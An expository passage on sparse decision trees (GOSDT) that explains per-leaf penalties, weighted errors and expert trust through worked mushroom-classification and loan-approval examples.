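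A second question, whether the mushroom's spores leave a green print, reduces these errors to 48. This improves accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so any penalty above about 0.009 per leaf would remove the question. The problem is that every error counts equally here. GOSDT lets the user count a poisonous mushroom labelled edible as ten times as bad as the opposite mistake. Under Lin and colleagues' formula for weighted errors, the second question is then worth about 0.017, nearly twice as much, so it stays in the tree under a larger penalty.

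Changing the weights doesn't help an expert who finds the tree uninformative. A mushroom expert knows many signs of a poisonous species and may not trust a tree that leaves them out. If smell will always be available, there is a good argument that a tree built for prediction should leave out features that add nothing once the smell is known, and that adding them to win the expert's trust would make the tree look better supported than it is. But if a collector has a cold, or the mushroom has been dried, a tree that uses other features would be more useful, even if it were less accurate on the original data.

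*Comprehensive decision tree models in bioinformatics* provides evidence against the idea that very small trees usually predict badly, but it doesn't address whether experts learn anything from such trees. An expert's trust in a model also doesn't prove that the model is good.

A larger tree may be worth its extra leaves even when its penalized cost is higher. At a penalty of 0.05 per leaf, the best loan tree ignores debt, and an experienced loan officer could reasonably object. Adding the debt split for borrowers with a missed payment raises the penalized cost from 0.34 to 0.37. However, the larger tree makes two fewer errors on the 100 loans, so the entire increase comes from the penalty on the third leaf. If the loan officers would rather read three leaves than leave out debt, the lender has set the penalty too high.
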